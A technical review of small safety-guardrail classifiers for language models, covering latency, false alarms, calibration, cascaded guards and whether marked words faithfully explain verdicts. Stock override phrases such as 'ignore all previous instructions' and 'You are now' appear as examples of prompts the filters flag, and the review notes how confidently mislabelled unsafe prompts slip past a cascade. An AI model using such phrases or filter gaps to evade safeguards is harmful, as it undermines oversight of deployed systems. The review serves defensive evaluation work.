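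*BabelSafe* (2026) reports smaller speed differences, also on an A100 and with the same software for every model. DuoGuard's 1.5B version took 21 ms per text, while Llama Guard 3 took 53 ms in its 1B version and 111 ms in its 8B version. A user waiting seconds for an answer would hardly notice any of these delays, but the differences matter more for hardware costs. At the 16-prompt rates in the table, with 256 tokens per prompt, a million prompts would occupy the A100 for a little over an hour with GLiGuard and almost 15 hours with Qwen3Guard-8B.

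### Why copied timings are not comparable

A GPU can process prompts faster in batches than one at a time. On the same hardware, GLiGuard classifies 34 prompts per second individually, or 29 ms each, and 253 per second in batches of 16, or 4 ms each. The 4 ms figure is the total time divided by the number of prompts, so each user waits longer than that for a verdict.

Islam and Surdeanu timed LEG without batching but copied GuardReasoner's times, 27 to 36 ms per prompt, from the GuardReasoner paper. They regard the comparison as fair because both used an H100, but the copied figures can't be times for single prompts. The 8B version generates about 260 tokens per prompt, and for each token the GPU has to read all the parameters from memory, about 16 GB at two bytes each. An H100 reads at most about 3.35 terabytes per second, so each token takes nearly 5 ms and the whole output more than a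 second. An average of 36 ms is only possible if the GPU handles many prompts at once. LEG's speed advantage for a single prompt is therefore far greater than the roughly threefold advantage they claim.

Their memory comparison, by contrast, overstates LEG's advantage. They say LEG xs is about 75 times as memory-efficient as GuardReasoner, which takes up 78 GB. But GuardReasoner's developers set their serving software to reserve 95% of the GPU's memory, which is why the 1B and 8B versions both show about 78 GB. The 8B version's parameters need about 16 GB, plus some working memory, which is still roughly five times what LEG large uses.

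Islam and Surdeanu also list a latency of 58.88 ms for the 1B version of Llama Guard 3, but Deng and colleagues, from whom they took the figure, report it for the 8B version. Prompt length also affects latency. Meta's model card gives 92.4 ms for the larger Llama Prompt Guard 2 on an A100 with 512 tokens, while Islam and Surdeanu measured 9.5 ms for the same model on an H100 with WildGuardMix prompts.

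*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), the paper on LR-GUARD, warns that speeds can't be compared directly across studies because hardware, batch size and test settings differ. Speed ratios within a single study also depend on batch size. When it outputs only a verdict, LR-GUARD is 133 times as fast as the guard it learned from on single prompts, but 23 times as fast on batches of 50.

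### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest, the test suite for exaggerated caution, has 250 safe prompts, many of which contain alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Islam and Surdeanu report the false-positive rate and F1 for LEG and the single-task baseline. They don't report recall, but it can be calculated from these figures and the prompt counts.

| Trained on | Encoder | False positives, baseline | False positives, LEG | Recall, baseline | Recall, LEG |
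|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 86M | 38.8% | 40.0% | 91% | 90% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 304M | 33.6% | 22.0% | 86% | 81.5% |
| WildGuardMix | 86M | 5.6% | 5.6% | 82.5% | 80% |
| WildGuardMix | 304M | 6.4% | 1.6% | 85% | 88.5% |
| ToxicChat | 86M | 12.4% | 6.8% | 58.5% | 62% |
| ToxicChat | 304M | 12.4% | 11.2% | 61% | 71.5% |

The training data affects the false-positive rate much more than the word-marking task does. Switching from AEGIS2.0 to WildGuardMix lowers the rate by 20 to 34 points for every model. Adding the word-marking task lowers it in four of the six pairs, by at most 12 points, and raises it slightly in one. Part of WildGuardMix's advantage comes from its XSTest-style harmless prompts.

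In three of the four pairs of encoder and dataset where LEG raises fewer false alarms than the baseline, its recall is also higher, so it is better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. In the fourth, the larger encoder with AEGIS2.0, LEG raises 29 fewer false alarms but misses nine more unsafe prompts, so it may only be less likely to flag any prompt.

LEG large trained on WildGuardMix has an F1 of 92.9 on XSTest. Deng and colleagues report 88.4 for the 8B Llama Guard 3 and 43.4 for the 1B version. The 1B model's score is lower than the 61.5 a filter would get by flagging all 450 prompts.

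Real conversations produce other kinds of false alarm. Zaratiana and colleagues inspected some of GLiGuard's errors and found that it had flagged the fragment "Her email inbox" as a privacy violation and a question about asking someone on a date as sexual content. It also flagged a prompt that opened with "ignore all previous instructions" and then asked for a marketing expert. Other supposed errors looked more like bad labels, such as the benchmark's "safe" label for "How much is a fatal dose?" They conclude that the true false-positive rate is lower than the benchmarks indicate, which is plausible, but they don't say how many errors they inspected or what share had doubtful labels.

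Large guards also flag many safe texts as unsafe. *Semalith v1.4* reports false-positive rates of 54.9% for Granite Guardian 3.3 and 47.4% for Semalith on 532 texts that the BeaverTails dataset labels safe. BeaverTails labels question-answer pairs, so some of these "safe" texts may contain a harmful question with a harmless answer, which would inflate both rates.

### Thresholds and calibration

LEG labels a prompt unsafe when it estimates a probability above 50% that the prompt is unsafe. On ToxicChat, LEG base has a recall of 89.5% and a precision of 54.1%, so in a test set with 350 unsafe prompts it catches about 313 and raises about 266 false alarms. Islam and Surdeanu reached an F1 of 75 with a tuned threshold but don't report the precision and recall behind it. If both were 75%, the model would catch about 263 unsafe prompts and raise about 88 false alarms, which is 178 fewer false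 alarms but 50 more misses.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 80% of the prompts it rates at 80% really are unsafe. For a calibrated classifier, the threshold with the best F1 follows from writing F1 as

F1 = 2 × correct alarms / (all alarms + all unsafe prompts).

Flagging one more prompt adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if the prompt is unsafe with probability p, adds 2p to the numerator on average. F1 therefore rises as long as 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold for p is half the best F1. With a best F1 of 75%, that would be 37.5%, below LEG's default of 50%. But the tuned threshold must have been above 50%, since lowering it would have made the false alarms worse. LEG base therefore overstated the probability that prompts were unsafe.

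Calibration can also fail because the mix of prompts changes. Suppose that a classifier is calibrated on AEGIS2.0, where 52% of the samples are unsafe, and then runs on traffic with a share u of unsafe prompts. If the safe and unsafe prompts otherwise look like those in training, the correct odds are

new odds = old odds × [u/(1 − u)] / [0.52/0.48].

A prompt rated 95% unsafe has odds of 19 to 1 of being unsafe. On traffic with 1% unsafe prompts, those odds fall to about 0.18 to 1, a probability of 15%. The operator would need a threshold above 99% to flag only prompts that are more likely unsafe than safe. On traffic with 7% unsafe prompts, as in ToxicChat, the threshold would be about 93%. This shift could explain why guards trained on balanced data raise so many false alarms on ToxicChat. It can't explain LEG base's low precision there, because that model was trained on ToxicChat.

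F1 also weights precision and recall equally, but an operator may care more about one than the other. If a missed unsafe prompt does nine times as much damage as a false alarm, a calibrated classifier should flag every prompt it gives more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes offer a crude version of this choice. Switching the 8B model from strict to loose raises its F1 by 14 points on ToxicChat and lowers it by 3 or 4 points on AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix. On ToxicChat, this switch changes F1 more than increasing the model's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters does.

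Because thresholds matter so much, recall at a fixed false-positive rate is more useful to an operator than a single F1 score. Meta's model card reports it alongside AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks malicious prompts above benign ones across all thresholds (1 is perfect). Between the first Llama Prompt Guard and the larger version of the second, recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%, while AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998.

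### Passing doubtful prompts to a larger model

An operator doesn't have to choose between a small guard and a large one. In a two-stage system, a cheap classifier checks every prompt, decides the clear cases itself and passes the doubtful ones to a larger guard. If the first stage takes time t₁, the second t₂, and a share r of the prompts goes on to the second, the average time per prompt is

t₁ + r × t₂.

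Zaratiana and colleagues measured 32 ms for GLiGuard and 428 ms for Qwen3Guard-8B on a 256-token prompt, using an A100. If GLiGuard runs first and only the doubtful 10% of prompts go on to Qwen3Guard-8B, the average is 75 ms per prompt, less than a fifth of the time for sending everything to the larger guard. The doubtful prompts take 460 ms because both models process them. The system saves time on average as long as GLiGuard classifies more than about 7% of prompts alone.

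One model can also serve as both stages. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) recommends guards that normally answer directly and reason only when a case calls for it. On eight A100s with batching, guards averaged 19 ms when answering directly and about 51 ms, or 171% more, with unrestricted reasoning. If the guard ran again with reasoning on a tenth of the prompts, the average would be about 24 ms.

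These averages combine separate timings, and neither Zaratiana and colleagues nor Islam and Surdeanu tested a two-stage system. In such a system, the larger guard can correct the small classifier's mistakes only on prompts the classifier marks as doubtful, so an unsafe prompt that the classifier labels safe with high confidence gets through. Poor calibration makes this worse, because the classifier's probabilities determine which prompts count as doubtful.

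If false alarms are the main problem, the operator can send only the prompts that the small classifier flags to a larger guard. The guardrail in the earlier example flags 585 of 10,000 prompts, 90 of them correctly, and misses 10 unsafe ones. If the larger guard confirms 90% of the correct alarms and dismisses 80% of the false ones, 81 correct alarms and 99 false ones remain. Precision then rises from 15% to 45%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. With GLiGuard and Qwen3Guard-8B, the average time would be 57 ms. The 80% is a guess and may be optimistic, because a safe prompt that misleads the small classifier may mislead the large one too.

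## Do the marked words show what the classifier relied on?

When LEG flags a prompt, a reviewer sees the verdict and the words that supposedly explain it. Because LEG computes the two in parallel, the marked words could look right even if the verdict rested on something else, such as a role-play at the start of the prompt. Islam and Surdeanu found that LEG's performance fell when they masked the marked words, and concluded that the explanations are faithful. Their experiment supports the weaker claim that the marked words matter to many of the verdicts, and the evidence is much stronger on AEGIS2.0 than on WildGuardMix.

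### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. People often confuse the two. Suppose a guardrail has learned to flag any prompt that opens with "You are now", and it flags a role-play about building a bomb for this reason alone. Marking "bomb" would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would mark "You are now", which would puzzle the reviewer but reveal a flaw in the guardrail.

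Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation gives the program's real reasoning.

People can't recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it, because they don't know how the model decided. Comparing the marked words with those chosen by a person or GPT-4o-mini therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against trusting a model just because its designers built it to explain itself. Such a model needs the same tests as an explanation method added afterwards.

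LEG illustrates why. Swapping the two outputs of its word layer after training would make it mark exactly the words it used to leave unmarked. This would make every explanation wrong without changing any verdict. If LEG's real marks are faithful, it is because the word layer and the layer that produces the verdict both learned to respond to the same words during training.

The result of any test will be a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies what the model does and a determined critic can always find a prompt where the explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

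### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores that have since become standard. Both rerun the classifier on altered text and need no human marks. If p(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to its own verdict on prompt x, and r is the set of cited words, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

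High comprehensiveness is good because it means the classifier loses confidence without the cited words. For sufficiency, though, a low score is good, because it means the cited words alone are almost enough for the verdict.

For the hacking prompt from earlier, with "hack", "steal", "personal" and "data" marked, invented probabilities could give these scores:

| Text that the classifier sees | Probability of "unsafe" | Score |
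|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt | 0.96 | |
| Everything except the four marked words | 0.20 | comprehensiveness 0.76 |
| Only the four marked words | 0.90 | sufficiency 0.06 |
| Everything except "hack" | 0.88 | comprehensiveness 0.08 |
| Only "hack" | 0.85 | sufficiency 0.11 |
| Everything except four other words, chosen at random | 0.91 | fall of 0.05 |

The four marked words do well on both scores. An explanation that cited only "hack" would do well on sufficiency, because that word alone is nearly enough to produce the verdict, but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves "steal personal data" in the text. The last row is a control that shows how much confidence the classifier loses when any four words are removed.

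Some methods score every word's importance instead of marking a fixed set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues remove the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the drops in confidence. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

### HateXplain: agreeing with people and being faithful

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) scored the two qualities separately for classifiers that detect hate speech, a task similar to detecting unsafe prompts. They collected about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and annotators also marked the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. They trained some classifiers on the labels alone and others on both the labels and the marked words. In the second group, they trained the model's attention weights (its internal weights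 for how much each word counts) to favour the words that people had marked.

To get an explanation, the researchers took either the five words with the highest attention or the five that LIME, a post-hoc method, ranked highest. The scores below are for three of their classifiers. BERT is an encoder in the same family as DeBERTa, and the BiRNN is an older, smaller type of network.

| Classifier | Source of the cited words | F1 against people's marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
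|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN, trained on marks | attention | 50.6 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BiRNN, trained on marks | LIME | 40.7 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT, labels only | attention | 49.7 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, labels only | LIME | 46.8 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT, trained on marks | attention | 41.1 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, trained on marks | LIME | 45.2 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The first row has the best agreement with people of the ten combinations in the study but the second-lowest comprehensiveness. Some of that gap comes from comparing different networks, since the fall in confidence depends on the classifier as well as the explanation. The first two rows avoid this problem because they explain the same classifier. Between those two, attention agrees better with people, and LIME is more faithful on both scores.

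Mathew and colleagues also varied how strongly training pushed attention towards the human marks. A stronger push improved accuracy, agreement with people and sufficiency, but lowered comprehensiveness. LEG's word layer similarly learns to reproduce reference marks. Such training rewards plausibility directly, but can leave faithfulness unchanged or make it worse.

### Masking LEG's marked words

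Islam and Surdeanu's test of LEG comes closest to comprehensiveness. They ranked the marked words in each test prompt by the word layer's confidence, masked the top one, two or three, and ran LEG again. They then scored the new verdicts against the dataset's labels. The unsafe F1 of LEG large fell as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on | Full prompt | One word masked | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
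| AEGIS2.0 | AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
| AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | 78.7 | 72.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 |
| AEGIS2.0 | ToxicChat | 71.2 | 55.8 | 46.1 | 38.5 |
| WildGuardMix | AEGIS2.0 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 59.8 | 47.1 |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
| WildGuardMix | ToxicChat | 63.6 | 53.5 | 47.5 | 46.0 |
| ToxicChat | AEGIS2.0 | 76.4 | 49.7 | 32.3 | 23.0 |
| ToxicChat | WildGuardMix | 63.8 | 52.3 | 41.0 | 33.7 |
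| ToxicChat | ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 56.8 |

F1 doesn't measure how many verdicts changed, but we can estimate this roughly by assuming that LEG's precision and recall were equal before the masking. On that assumption, masking three words lowered recall on AEGIS2.0 from 88% to about 25%, so roughly seven in ten of the prompts that LEG had caught now passed as safe. On WildGuardMix, recall fell from 88% to between 64% and 71%, depending on how many false alarms the masking also removed, so at least seven in ten of the caught prompts kept their unsafe verdict without the three words that were supposed to explain it best.

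Many WildGuardMix prompts are long because they wrap a request in several jailbreak tactics, so three words may be only a small part of the evidence. Training data also matters, since the LEG trained on WildGuardMix lost the least F1 from masking three words on each of the three test sets. The dataset's harmless prompts with alarming words may have taught it to judge the whole context. Those prompts also helped LEG on XSTest. A classifier that depends less on single words is probably a better guardrail, but marked words explain less of its decisions.

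Scoring the test by F1 also makes the result depend on the dataset's labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against this because an explanation should account for wrong verdicts as well as right ones. Suppose LEG wrongly flags a question about killing a computer process and marks "kill". If masking "kill" changes the verdict to safe, the mark was probably faithful, but F1 goes up because the new verdict matches the label, and Islam and Surdeanu would count that rise as evidence against LEG. F1 also stays the same when confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.55, because the verdict is still "unsafe". Reporting the change in LEG's own probability would fix both problems.

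### Deleting ARBITER's cited phrases

ARBITER, a later guardrail with 8 billion parameters, outputs its reasoning, then a verdict and a list of phrases cited from the prompt. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, tested those phrases with a proper comprehensiveness score. They took the unsafe prompts that ARBITER caught and deleted the first cited phrase, the first two, the first three, or all of them. After each deletion, they reran the whole guardrail and measured the fall in the probability of "unsafe", which averaged 0.99 before any deletions.

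The table gives comprehensiveness with every cited phrase deleted and, in brackets, the average over the four deletion steps. (This average is also called AOPC, though it uses numbers of phrases instead of percentages of tokens.)

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 0.81 (0.69) | 0.61 (0.44) | 0.68 (0.58) |
| WildGuardMix | 0.73 (0.62) | 0.44 (0.30) | 0.64 (0.54) |
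| ToxicChat | 0.78 (0.70) | 0.58 (0.43) | 0.57 (0.49) |

ARBITER's scores follow a similar pattern to LEG's and are again lowest for training and testing on WildGuardMix. But prompt length is a weaker explanation here, because the test deleted every phrase ARBITER had cited, however many there were. After the deletion, its average probability of "unsafe" was still 0.56. ARBITER reaches a verdict in its reasoning before it writes the final label, so that probability is probably close to 0 or 1 for most prompts. If so, ARBITER still flagged somewhat more than half of the prompts, and the cited phrases were at most part of the reason it flagged them.

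Islam and colleagues conclude that the cited phrases are strongly connected to ARBITER's unsafe verdicts. That is a fair conclusion for AEGIS2.0. But they tested only correct unsafe verdicts, so their results don't cover false alarms, where a reviewer would benefit most from knowing what the verdict was based on.

### Other reasons for the verdict to change

Both tests assume that if the verdict changes, the guardrail must have relied on the missing words. The verdict could change for other reasons, and neither paper includes the controls that would rule them out.

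The most serious problem is that deleting the marked words can remove the harm itself. "How to kill someone?" becomes "How to someone?", which is no longer a dangerous request. An accurate guardrail should label the new prompt safe, whatever it relied on to judge the original. A large fall in confidence may therefore show only that the marked words are the harmful part of the prompt, in which case the test measures plausibility rather than what the classifier relied on.

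Two experiments would separate these effects. The first is to show people the masked prompts and keep only those they still judge unsafe. If LEG now labels one of these prompts safe, it must have relied on the masked words. The second is to give LEG's masked prompts to an unrelated guardrail such as WildGuard. If WildGuard changes its verdict as often as LEG does, the test has mostly measured a property of the prompts. If LEG changes its verdict much more often, its marks contain information about LEG in particular.

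A classifier may also lose confidence because removing any words disturbs it. The usual control is to remove the same number of random words, which DeYoung and colleagues did ten times for each dataset. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, removing the words with the highest attention weights lowered confidence by 0.037, and removing random words lowered it by 0.034. The drop of 0.037 would look like weak evidence of faithfulness on its own, but it is almost no evidence when removing random words produces nearly the same drop.

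For LEG, a fair control would mask unmarked nouns and verbs, since removing "the" barely changes a prompt's meaning. The effect of masking arbitrary words probably does not explain the results on AEGIS2.0, because masking three such words is unlikely to let through most of the prompts that LEG had caught. On WildGuardMix, where F1 fell by only 10 points, random masking could account for a larger share of the drop.

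Text with gaps is also unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's output on it may be a poor guide to its behaviour on normal prompts. If Islam and Surdeanu replaced words with a mask symbol, this could be a particular problem for LEG, because its encoder learned to fill gaps with plausible words during pretraining. DeYoung and colleagues compare their scores with ROAR, a method from Hooker and colleagues (2019) that retrains the model for each share of the input removed. Retraining puts gaps in the training data, but it produces a new model, which may rely on different words from the original. Replacing "hack into" with "log into" leaves the model unchanged and the sentence grammatical, but it also removes the harm, so it would need the check by people or by a second guardrail as well.

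Deletion tests have trouble with redundant words too. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these tests assume each part of the text contributes independently. In the invented example, "hack" had a comprehensiveness of only 0.08 because "steal" still supported the verdict after "hack" was deleted. A sufficiency test would help and would be simple to run, but neither paper reports one. LEG would receive only "hack steal personal data", and its probability of "unsafe" should stay near the original. But any guardrail might label a bare list of alarming words unsafe, so this test also needs a control, such as the same number of alarming words from a harmless prompt.

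LEG also allows a check that doesn't require deleting words. Its verdict score is a weighted sum of one term per token, so anyone with the released model can rank the tokens by their terms and compare the ranking with the marked words. This takes a single pass per prompt. The terms are an imperfect standard, but if the marked words contributed no more than the unmarked ones, there would be reason to doubt the marks.

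### Verdicts that can only use the marked words

Another way to get faithful marks is to build a classifier that can't use any other words. DeYoung and colleagues describe such a design by Lei and colleagues (2016), which has two models. The first selects words from the whole text, and the second predicts the label from those words alone. Training both together teaches the first model to select words that are useful to the second. The first model doesn't need human marks, though it can learn from them too.

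DeYoung and colleagues regard this kind of explanation as faithful by construction and don't test its faithfulness. It may not be plausible, though, because the selected words can differ from those people would mark. On e-SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate, the version trained without human marks predicted almost as well as the version trained with them (F1 of 90.3 against 91.7), but its selected words agreed much less with people's (F1 of 37.9 against 69.2).

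The restriction can reduce accuracy. DeYoung and colleagues could run both designs with BERT on five datasets. The model that read the full text did better on four and tied on the fifth, scoring 97.0 against 91.4 on movie reviews and 87.0 against 71.9 on FEVER. The two designs also differ in other ways, so the restriction may not account for the whole gap.

A guardrail would have this drawback whenever safety depends on context. "Kill" alone doesn't show whether the prompt is about a person or a computer process, so the selector would have to pass on "process" as well. The guarantee is also incomplete because the selector reads the whole prompt. It could in effect classify the prompt itself and pass on "kill" only when it has classified it as harmful. The second model would then depend entirely on "kill", but the real reason for the verdict would be hidden in the selector.

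An operator could imitate this design with LEG, without retraining it, by ignoring its prompt classifier and calling a prompt unsafe whenever LEG marks at least one word. The verdict would then always agree with the marks, and LEG's training labels presumably follow this rule already. Islam and Surdeanu don't report how accurate such verdicts would be, or how often they would differ from the prompt classifier's.

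### How LIME and SHAP choose words

Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG's marks with those of two post-hoc methods, which probe a finished classifier from outside. They applied both methods to the single-task baseline, the version of LEG without a word layer.

LIME learns a simple approximation of the classifier around one prompt:

1. It makes 1,500 copies of the prompt, each with a random set of words removed.
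2. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the probability of "unsafe".
3. It fits a linear model that predicts this probability from the words that are present. Copies that resemble the original prompt count for more, and the linear model may use at most 25 words.
4. It takes each word's coefficient in the linear model as the word's importance.

If z_i is 1 when word i is present and 0 when it is missing, the linear model is

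p ≈ b + Σ_i w_i z_i,

and w_i is the importance of word i. A coefficient of 0.3 for "hack" means that the probability of "unsafe" is about 30 points higher, on average, in copies that contain the word.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Here the players are the tokens, and the gain is the rise in the probability of "unsafe" as tokens are added to the prompt. A token's Shapley value is the rise it causes, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be added.

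Suppose that only "hack" and "steal" matter, and that the classifier gives a prompt a 0.05 probability of being unsafe with neither word, 0.85 with "hack" alone, 0.75 with "steal" alone and 0.95 with both. Adding "hack" first raises the probability by 0.80, and adding it second raises it by 0.20, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.50. "Steal" adds 0.70 or 0.10, so its value is 0.40. The two values add up to 0.90, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.95. Deleting one word at a time would credit "hack" with only 0.20 and "steal" with only 0.10, so Shapley values handle redundant words better.

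Twelve tokens give 4,096 possible sets, and each extra token doubles the number, so SHAP estimates the values from a selection of sets. Islam and Surdeanu added up the values of the tokens within each word. For both methods, they then marked every word that scored above a threshold, chosen to give the best F1 on development data.

These methods are much slower than LEG's single pass. At LEG base's speed of about 8 milliseconds per prompt, the 1,500 runs for one LIME explanation would take around 12 seconds, though batching them would make this much faster.

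### What the comparison with LEG measures

For the larger encoder, trained and tested on the same dataset, the F1 scores for marked words were:

| | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
| Word tagger | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| LEG | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

The scores measure plausibility against the synthetic labels. These labels favour LEG because it was trained on them, while LIME and SHAP used them only to set a threshold. Islam and Surdeanu nonetheless take the low scores as a sign that post-hoc methods are less effective.

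A method can score well in this comparison without explaining anything a prompt classifier did. The clearest example is the word tagger, which learned only to mark words and gives no verdict on the prompt, so its marks can't show what a verdict was based on. It still scores 69.5 on AEGIS2.0, far above SHAP.

A faithful explanation may also score low. If the baseline flags a prompt because of its opening role-play, LIME and SHAP should mark the role-play, but the comparison counts those words as errors. The threshold may also lower their scores, because even a safe prompt contains words that push the baseline slightly towards "unsafe", and any word marked in a safe prompt is an error. This could be one reason both methods do worst on ToxicChat, where more than 93% of the prompts are safe.

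### Evidence on the faithfulness of post-hoc methods

LIME did better in studies that measured faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues compared it with attention weights on their seven datasets, and LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all of them, though it agreed less with people's marks than attention weights did on five. The table shows comprehensiveness, averaged over their five cutoffs, for the datasets where they used BERT.

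| Dataset and task | Attention | LIME | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (positive or negative) | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (how two sentences relate) | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

LIME has a built-in advantage in this test because it chooses words by removing them and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes, and comprehensiveness scores them in nearly the same way. This similarity may explain some of LIME's lead over attention. Its lead over random words is still large enough to show that it finds words the classifier's output depends on. In HateXplain, LIME beat attention on comprehensiveness for three of the four classifiers that allowed the comparison, and on sufficiency for all four. Neither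 study tested SHAP.

The choice of score can also decide which method looks most faithful. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of BERT classifier retrained on the HateXplain posts, using attention as the explanation for both. SRA trains the attention to match people's marks while it learns the labels. MRP learns to predict hidden marks first, then the labels. In the standard version of each, SRA's attention matched people's marks more closely (an F1 of 65.1 against 50.4) and had better sufficiency (−0.013 against 0.067), while MRP had better comprehensiveness (0.479 against 0.417).

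Muscato and colleagues then used softer versions of the two faithfulness scores, which disturb each word in proportion to its attention weight instead of deleting a fixed set. MRP did best on both, which reversed the ranking on sufficiency even though the posts and the type of explanation were the same. They used one random seed for each model, so some of the gaps may be noise. People's marks were not a firm standard either, since the annotators' agreement on which words to mark had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

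None of these studies compares LEG's marks with a post-hoc explanation of LEG itself. That comparison would require running LIME and SHAP on LEG's own prompt classifier, taking the same number of words from each method and from LEG's marks, and comparing both faithfulness scores with those for random words. Because LIME has an advantage in deletion tests, better scores for LEG would be more convincing. Slightly worse scores would be harder to interpret, and LEG's marks might still be the better choice for a live guardrail because they need only one pass.

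## Is written reasoning a better explanation than marked words?

Marked words poorly explain a verdict that depends on context. If a guardrail wrongly flags "How do I kill a frozen process?" and marks "kill", the mark doesn't show how it misread the question. If it correctly passes the prompt, it marks nothing and so gives no reason. A written explanation could state that the user wants to stop a program. Some guardrails generate a reasoning trace with the verdict. These traces can express more than marked words, but there is little evidence that they are more faithful. They also add little accuracy when the model and training data stay the same.

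### The case for reasoning

*GuardReasoner* argues that guards trained only on labels reason badly, give no explanation and depend on a fixed list of harms. Its developers gave GPT-4o each training example with the correct labels and asked for the reasoning steps that connect them. This produced 460,000 steps for about 127,000 examples. A smaller language model learned to generate the steps and then the verdict. It then answered the examples several times, and when only some of its answers were right, it learned to prefer those and their reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter version reached an average F1 of 81.1 on six prompt benchmarks, against 78.0 for WildGuard. Without any extra training, asking GPT-4o to reason raised its average from 70.0 to 78.0, but asking GPT-4 raised its average only from 76.6 to 76.9.

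NVIDIA's *Safety Through Reasoning* also claims that reasoning helps a guard learn from less data and cope with unfamiliar prompts. The scores that Islam and colleagues list for NVIDIA's guards are consistent with the second claim. An 8-billion-parameter guard trained on AEGIS2.0 with reasoning traces scored 83.4 on WildGuardMix, against 82.1 for AegisGuard, which has the same training set but doesn't reason. On AEGIS2.0 itself, the reasoning guard scored 85.7 and AegisGuard 86.8. This evidence is weak because the gaps are only about a point and the guards come from separate studies.

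Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkGuard*, also trained a guard on explanations from larger models, but their guard gives its verdict before the explanation. The same base model trained on labels alone had an average F1 of 72.3 on four benchmarks. Adding explanations raised this to 74.8, with gains of 7.5 points on ToxicChat and 4.9 on WildGuardMix and small losses on the other two. Text that comes after a verdict can't influence it, so the gain must come from training. LEG's word labels may help its verdicts in the same way. An operator can also save most of the running time by stopping ThinkGuard after the verdict.

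### How ARBITER weighs two readings of a prompt

Islam and colleagues object to showing the correct label to the model that writes the training traces, because this teaches a guard to defend a decision that somebody has already made. ARBITER's traces come from its own base model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which sees only the prompt. When ARBITER checks a prompt, it generates five pieces of text in order:

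1. The safe hypothesis gives the strongest plausible harmless reading of the prompt, in at most 24 tokens.
2. The unsafe hypothesis gives the strongest plausible harmful reading, also in at most 24 tokens.
3. The deliberation compares the two and decides which one the prompt supports better, in at most 40 tokens.
4. The winner is a single word, "safe" or "unsafe".
5. The final answer repeats the label and, for an unsafe prompt, lists the phrases responsible, copied exactly from the prompt.

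For the frozen process, the safe hypothesis might be that the user wants to close a program that has stopped responding, and the unsafe one might be that "kill" refers to violence. The deliberation should then include the point that a process is not a person.

For training, Islam and colleagues combined the base model's hypotheses and deliberation with the dataset's correct label and LEG's word labels. The base model wrote the deliberation without access to the correct label, so in some training examples the deliberation presumably supports one verdict and the label gives the other. GuardReasoner's examples avoid this mismatch, but their reasoning was written to fit a known answer.

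### A loss that gives the label more weight

Ordinary fine-tuning averages the cross-entropy over all the tokens that the model should generate. A long trace then gets most of the weight, though a wrong label matters far more than an awkward phrase in the reasoning. ARBITER's training averages the loss within each component of the output and then adds up the averages:

L = Σ_c λ_c L_c, where L_c = (1/n_c) Σ_i −log p(t_i).

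Here n_c is the number of tokens in component c, p(t_i) is the probability the model gives to the correct token t_i, and λ_c is a fixed weight. The table shows the effect on an output of 110 tokens. The weights are ARBITER's, but the token counts for the phrases and the formatting are invented.

| Component | Tokens | Share of the weight, ordinary loss | λ | Share of the weight, ARBITER's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
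| Hypotheses and deliberation | 88 | 80% | 0.1 | 4% |
| Winner | 1 | 1% | 0.5 | 19% |
| Final label | 1 | 1% | 1.0 | 37% |
| Cited phrases | 5 | 5% | 1.0 | 37% |
| Formatting | 15 | 14% | 0.1 | 4% |

Without the reasoning and the winner, the label would have about 5% of the weight under the ordinary loss. Adding a trace therefore cuts the label's share to about a fifth of that.

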